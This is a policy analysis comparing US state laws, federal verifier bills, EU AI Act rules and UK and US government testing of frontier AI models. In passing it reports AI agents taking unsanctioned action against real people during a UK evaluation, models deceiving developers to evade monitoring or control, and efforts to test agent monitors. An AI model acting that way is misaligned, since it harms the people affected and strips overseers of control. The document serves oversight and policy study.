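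Illinois defines a critical safety incident much as California does. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less damage than that qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. Illinois therefore has much the same gap, and its auditors have no express duty to look for unreported incidents.

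| Law or bill | Large developer | Outside examination | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | 72 hours |
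| California AB 1 (bill) | Over 10^25 operations and $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state | 24 hours |

All four shorten the deadline when lives are in imminent danger, and AB 1 shortens it to one hour. The lower computing threshold comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text. Measuring size by research spending would cover well-funded laboratories with no product, which Illinois leaves out. It is also a low bar for the leading companies.

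Embedded evaluators could answer questions that someone who reads documents once a year cannot, such as whether staff follow the framework day to day. The state would assign them, so a developer could not end the arrangement, as Anthropic and OpenAI now can. Finding enough evaluators would be difficult. If California assigned each of five developers six evaluators, as many as METR has at Anthropic, it would need 30, nearly as many people as METR employs.

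Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill with Encode and the Secure AI Project. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that he has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The same sponsors support a more aggressive bill, SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker. SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and independent evaluators would verify them. The state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research.

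Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, cites urgency because he thinks AI could begin to improve itself without human help in 2027. Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, assuming its sponsors fix some technical problems. He expects critics to call it a favour to the leading laboratories, and answers that its meaningful restrictions apply only to those laboratories.

The first support from inside the companies came from individuals who were not announcing company policy. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among those who welcomed both bills, along with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes Google will support them. A Microsoft white paper recommends government evaluation of advanced models, which is close to the principle of AB 1 but is not an endorsement of the bill.

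The legislature begins its main work on the bills on 4 January 2027. If AB 1 passes, it will go to the new governor, Xavier Becerra, not Newsom. Congress could still override it, because a federal discussion draft would suspend state rules on AI model development for three years.

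## Federal bills that would license private verifiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. It would suspend state rules and replace them with a federal system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to assess frontier developers. Two more House versions and a stricter Senate bill have followed. All of them use IVOs, but they differ on what a bad report leads to and on whether states may keep their own laws.

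### How licensed verification works

The government first sets an outcome that developers have to achieve, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, but does not specify how to check it. Private organizations then apply for licences as independent verification organizations (IVOs), each proposing its own way to measure whether a developer achieves the outcome. The government licenses those that have an adequate plan and are independent of the AI industry. A developer must hire a licensed IVO but may choose which one. The IVO examines the developer and reports to both the developer and the government. The government can revoke an IVO's licence if its work is poor.

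Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO has to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough, so a developer can't pass by setting itself easy rules.

Fathom, the group that campaigns for this approach, promoted it in California before it reached Congress. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage to encourage them to take part. Governor Newsom signed a later version in September 2026. The federal bills of June and July make verification compulsory, so developers need less incentive, and the bills protect the verifiers from lawsuits instead.

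### The June draft

Under the Great American draft, CAISI would license the IVOs, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the audits would happen every six months. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the IVO would both check that the developer follows its framework and judge whether the framework is adequate.

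For three years, the draft would also pre-empt any state or local law aimed specifically at developing AI models. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as Illinois's, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could pre-empt the frontier laws of all three states. DLA Piper's reading fits the summary better, since those laws regulate how developers test and manage their models.

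Pre-emption drew the most criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would be a "generational mistake" because it set a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group opposed to the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing in return. Haworth's claim is overstated, because the draft would leave many of those laws in place and would create a federal audit duty. But states would have lost their power to set stricter rules for developers just as Illinois was about to use it.

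### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A *large* frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year. A *very large* frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over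 the same period, and must also retain an IVO. OpenAI would have met both of these thresholds on its 2025 figures alone, with $13 billion in revenue and $19 billion in research and development costs.

A company must meet both financial conditions to count as large, so a laboratory that spends $20 billion without selling anything would not qualify. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must take account of more efficient algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

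The annual audit closely follows the Illinois clause and uses the same standard, whether the developer has "substantially complied". It covers only the developer's own framework, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which Illinois does not do. Auditors would also be entitled to access personnel and systems as well as records.

The bill contradicts itself on whether the government may read the full audit report. One clause requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit report. Another gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to a redacted version.

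The definition of an incident is broader than the one in Illinois law. Stolen weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so developers would have to report some incidents that the state laws don't cover.

### From an IVO's report to an emergency order

An IVO would assess a very large developer continuously and report at least every six months. It could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those connected with models the company uses only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to report any material limits on its access. The IVO could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for the result. An accounting firm could therefore hire a biosecurity laboratory for part of an assessment, much as Miles Brundage suggests for audit teams.

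The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it, and send the government the IVO's opinion. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the full report. If the IVO discovers that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

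These provisions deal with much of the redaction problem in Illinois. They are weaker on what a developer must do after a bad report, and the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* reasonably calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart". The government can fine a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but not for failing the assessment. The bill also doesn't directly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrective action.

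The same essay says this visibility comes with "a big stick". If an IVO finds that inadequate safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, even before completing a full investigation.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

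The bill's process would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). The bill would instead set deadlines, require written reasons and provide for court review. But it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary and the developer could easily disagree about whether a risk qualifies.

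Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a new violation. A 90-day breach could therefore cost $90 million, compared with the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI could still easily pay that, since it spent about $227 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

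### When verification would begin

A developer's duty to retain an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take on a client, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence, so the duty has no fixed start date.

If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have to issue the licensing rules by 28 August, and large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by 1 March 2028. If the first IVO received its licence on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The first IVO report might not arrive until June 2029. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 180-fold between the signing of the law and that report.

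A strict Under Secretary might take much longer to license anyone, because every part of an applicant's plan must be "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. METR has warned that a test before release can't settle whether a well-behaved model is hiding its misbehaviour, so the standard may be impossible to meet if read literally. No developer would have to hire an IVO until one was licensed. A more lenient reading would start the system sooner but allow in verifiers with weaker methods.

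The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and threats to their independence. Under the same assumptions, its first report would be due nine months before any developer had to hire an IVO. Congress could therefore learn early whether there were too few verifiers, but it would not learn much about their behaviour until later reports.

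### Competition and current methods

Supporters mainly argue that licensed verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours new technology. Fathom makes the same argument and adds that competing organizations can "sharpen their methods" while the government removes those whose work fails.

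Tests need to be replaced often. A law that required developers to use METR's January 2026 tasks, for example, would have been out of date almost immediately. The July bill requires every applicant to explain how its methods will stay current, and an IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

But the bill gets this flexibility by leaving the methods out of the statute, and Congress could do the same for a government tester. The case for private verifiers therefore depends on whether they would use that flexibility better. They can pay more than most agencies and may be harder for politicians to influence. Several firms are also more likely than a single agency to try different approaches, and one firm's mistake would not affect every developer.

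All this assumes that several IVOs exist. A single IVO with room for one client would be enough to start the countdown to the compliance deadline for every very large developer. If there were still only one a year later, the developers would have to queue for it, and it would have little reason to improve.

### Choosing the easiest verifier

If developers have enough verifiers to choose from, they might pick the most lenient. Only a few companies are very large, so each client could provide a large part of an IVO's income. A verifier that demanded expensive changes might lose its client to a rival that asked for less. The July bill does not set how long a developer must keep the same IVO or require the developer to explain a change. The Under Secretary could address this in the rules on conflicts of interest, but the bill does not require it.

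Supporters can reply that a lenient IVO would risk its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep it only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

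Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could collect fees for years before a failure exposed it. The government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of an IVO that served several developers, because those developers would all need a replacement at once.

Courts would do little more to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, however poor its judgement. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, and the penalty is loss of the licence rather than a fine.

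Without the immunity, one lawsuit could bankrupt any small verifier, and few insurers would want to cover the risk. The bill's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, roughly 90 to 160 times METR's estimated annual spending on technical salaries. Congress could instead protect small organizations by capping their liability, which would still leave them something to lose if they were negligent.

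The best safeguard against lenient verifiers is probably the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments at any time, including to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a second IVO regularly checked a sample of the first one's work, leniency could be discovered without waiting for a disaster. Choosing the samples and resolving disagreements would take money and expert staff, and the July bill provides little of either. Supporters of the IVO model have good reason to press for this funding, because revocation is a weak threat unless someone checks the verifiers' work.

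### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July bill would have verifiers judge whether risk mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. They would find this standard very hard to apply.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $60 billion in benefits over a year, and estimates a one per cent chance that it will cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is five per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. The result changes at three per cent, but nobody can currently estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to distinguish one per cent from five, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

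The developer also knows the most about the expected benefits and has a strong incentive to give a high estimate. If the IVO accepted an estimate of $120 billion instead of $60 billion, the acceptable chance of the same disaster would double to six per cent. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or over what period.

A model could also pass without a safeguard that is clearly worth its cost. If a $10 million measure would halve the one per cent chance in the example, it would reduce expected losses by $10 billion. But the definition does not require the measure, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would assess each safeguard separately and show that this one is worth adding.

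In the standard's defence, any rule that allows some risk must set a limit, and compliance with a fixed limit on the probability of disaster would be just as hard to measure. Some models also reduce catastrophic risks, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do, and a rule that ignored benefits might keep them off the market. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have trial data on both. An IVO would have no record of past AI catastrophes and no controlled experiment to rely on.

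The Under Secretary could make the standard more workable by specifying which benefits count and requiring every safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes. Without such rules, IVOs would probably call the result acceptable if a developer followed good industry practice, which may be a sensible test but is not the one in the bill.

### Pre-emption in July and in November

The July bill would pre-empt fewer state laws than the June draft, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The bill would therefore end the country's only audit mandate for frontier developers and prevent California from requiring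 embedded evaluators under AB 1.

The bill could also leave a year in which no law requires developers to keep a safety framework. It sets no later start date for pre-emption, so California would presumably lose the power to enforce its own framework duty as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish the federal framework. Companies might keep their existing frameworks anyway.

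Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill does not. The bill's incident-reporting system is open to the public, so an employee could report an incident such as a loss of control without waiting for the company, but an employee who knew that the company had misled its IVO would have no equivalent channel.

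On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill no longer pre-empts stronger state laws. The Illinois audit could therefore continue, and California could still adopt AB 1. The revised bill keeps the IVOs and the federal power to block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards.

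The revised bill has no Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Pre-emption was probably a large part of the July version's appeal to Republicans and to developers who want a single national rule. Without it, companies might have to pay for both a state and a federal audit that check many of the same things. The two governments could avoid most of the duplication by accepting each other's reports, and the Illinois Act already allows for a comparable federal law.

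### Approval before release under the MONITOR Act

In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. On 3 December, he introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger package, according to Targeted News Service.

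Hashim and colleagues describe a federal proposal that would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and use independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would instead have government evaluators test the models.

Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer may release a model while its IVO is still working, and the government has to justify stopping the release. Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait for permission, so a missing assessment would delay the product. Developers would therefore have good reason to give verifiers prompt access, but also more reason to look for a quick and friendly verifier. A shortage of verifiers would also be a bigger problem under MONITOR, because several developers might want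 approval in the same month.

| Bill | Work for licensed verifiers | Federal power over models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American draft, June 2026 | Audits of large developers every six months | Fines and court injunctions | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Continuous assessment of very large developers, with reports at least every six months | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Permanently displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
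| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Assessments for a federal evaluation system | Can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Assessments for a federal approval system | Approval required before release | Stronger state laws remain |

### Support and prospects

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, though he added that it still had flaws. Fathom also supports the bill. A later announcement on Capitol Releases said that Public Knowledge, a technology-focused consumer group, backed it after Trahan had worked with the group on its criticisms of the draft.

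This support was for the July version. Bullock's praise may not apply to the revised bill, which critics of pre-emption have less reason to oppose.

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House had also referred it to the Science Committee. On 1 September, Trahan publicly urged Energy and Commerce to take it up. The June draft was only a basis for discussion, and its frontier provisions are now mainly in the FRONTIER Act.

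Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan and Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings easier to get, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Developers that follow the instructions of the White House's SI Force will have to engage external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December, although no federal licence for such auditors exists yet.

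## Testing by government bodies and the European Union's rules on outside evaluators

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to an advanced AI model, have experts examine it and fine a developer that refuses. The US Congress is still debating such a power. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to bring in outside evaluators themselves. Britain and the United States have capable government testers, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

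### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with *systemic risk*. Under Article 51, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of business users. The threshold does not depend on revenue, so a company with few sales but a very capable model is covered once it offers the model in the EU, though it would be exempt from the audit duty in Illinois.

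Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and threats to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 55 does not require the developer to use outside evaluators, and the duty to do so comes from a voluntary code.

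### The code's promise and its two exceptions

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter promise to have independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' permission.

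A developer does not need outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already been through a full risk assessment, or that was on the market before the code. This exception saves testers from repeating work on minor updates, which is useful in a field with few testers. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, partly using quick benchmark tests.

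The second exception applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search, so a developer could go ahead without outside tests if nobody suitable applied in about four weeks. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and justify the lack of outside tests in its report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules.

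This second exception is more worrying, because METR cannot fill its own posts and other testers are much smaller. The shortage could turn an exception for unusual cases into a common excuse. The AI Office could prevent some of this by checking whether the developer offered realistic terms and enough time.

The code also covers testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, including its chain of thought and the variant with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. They also promise a safe harbour, meaning they will not sue or ban evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. None of the American state laws gives outside testers comparable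 protection.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises about evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, but it has made no promise there to let outsiders do so. The 180 or more organisations mentioned in some news reports from the summer of 2026 signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

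### The AI Office's own powers

The AI Office can evaluate a model without relying on evaluators the developer has chosen. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

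Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, a developer can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, the maximum would be $390 million. OpenAI spends that amount in about 41 hours, but it is 390 times the largest fine Illinois can impose for a first violation.

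The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August 2026 the AI Office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

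The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But an evaluation requires much more than an information request, and the office may not have the staff for many evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit is about the size of METR but has to cover every systemic-risk model on the EU market.

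*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report serious incidents at that time, so the episode does not show how well the new system works, and a similar incident now would be a better test.

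### UK AISI works by agreement

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. The institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No British statute requires a developer to give it a model. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

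These arrangements have let UK AISI test more than finished models. One of its teams attacks the monitors that frontier companies use to supervise their AI agents, which an outsider could not do without the companies' help. UK AISI also tests public models, which requires no special permission. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyberattack ability.

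The best recent example of its work is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models. Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find, so a model had to discover its own way in.

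Each model worked without human help and with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
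| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 to 100 per cent, so the result is much clearer than UK AISI's earlier 7 in 10 for Sol on an easier network. At the median cost, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have come to about $2,000, which OpenAI spends in under a second. Preparing the test cost more, since UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but two models solved it the first time it was used. It now needs a harder network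 to find the limits of their abilities.

### How the result bears on OpenAI's rating

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity. A model can earn that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that UK AISI's result supports the rating on this second ground.

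The evidence has some weaknesses. Nobody was watching the network and responding to the attack, as a company's security team would. A configuration mistake also left the target less hardened than UK AISI intended by giving the models more access at the start, though they still had no login details. But Sol failed every time, apparently with the same extra access, so the mistake alone can't explain the Astra models' success. UK AISI describes the result as a minimum estimate of what these models can do.

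The test provides little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra was safe to release, because UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Once a model has a Critical rating, its safety depends mainly on its safeguards and on who can get access to it. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. Checking these measures would have required a different test.

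UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and the public report followed two weeks later. In this case, UK AISI and OpenAI agreed. If UK AISI had found that OpenAI was underrating the danger of the model, it could have told OpenAI and ministers, but it could not have delayed the launch.

Government testers can also cause harm. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later published an investigation of the model's behaviour and described the changes to its own security. It kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. A law that lets the government demand a dangerous model should probably also set security standards for the government's laboratory.

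### American agreements and the June order

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, also depends on agreements with developers. It signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

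On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, and directs national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating AI risks, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Sharing is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, though the full period would be much longer than the three working days UK AISI once had with a Claude model. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May.

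### The September accord and its deadlines

In September six companies signed the White House's accord on superintelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to some dates on 3 December, when they met the government's SI Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

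By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up a team of its own and engage an outside auditor to keep watch on the safety of its models, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, it is to announce a plan for technical controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. It must have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

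Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report a year later without missing a deadline. The board committee would then have reviewed the company's compliance long before receiving the auditor's findings. An auditor hired on the last possible day might also have to wait a month for the company to write the standards that the audit is supposed to check.

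None of the December deadlines covers who is qualified to be an auditor, what access the auditor gets or who reads the report. Anthropic and OpenAI already have METR staff working with them and could perhaps count that as an external audit. The other companies could hire an accounting firm to check paperwork. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argued that the accord needs rules for auditors, because without them careless auditors will undercut those who do the work properly. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules, but the argument is good. Companies have only four weeks between the announcement and the hiring deadline, which gives them a strong reason to choose whoever is available.

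Still, the accord has brought in Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code. Well before the first Illinois audits in 2028, it could also show what companies ask for when they can write an auditor's instructions themselves.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut proposed compulsory government testing in 2025, before any of the federal bills on private verifiers. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the act's main provisions.

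The department would have 90 days from enactment to start the programme. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the weights, code and training data. No developer has announced giving an outsider nearly this much access. The department's attacks on the model would have to be at least as strong as those it expected from real attackers, and some of the tests could be classified. It would also arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible.

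Nobody could release a covered model, even as a free download, without complying with the programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. That minimum would add less than half a per cent to OpenAI's daily spending, although Biometric Update says the fine would hurt even the largest companies. The ban on release would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

The ban applies to developers that don't take part, though, and the bill as described has no pass mark, so a developer that handed over everything and received an alarming report would still have met the condition for release. The sponsors seem to have meant the programme mainly to gather evidence for a permanent system, which the department would have to recommend to Congress within 360 days. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for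 superintelligence, including nationalisation.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, has warned that testing before release is "not enough" and should be combined with reports of harm afterwards. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, unlike the later bills and the state laws, has no standing system for incident reports.

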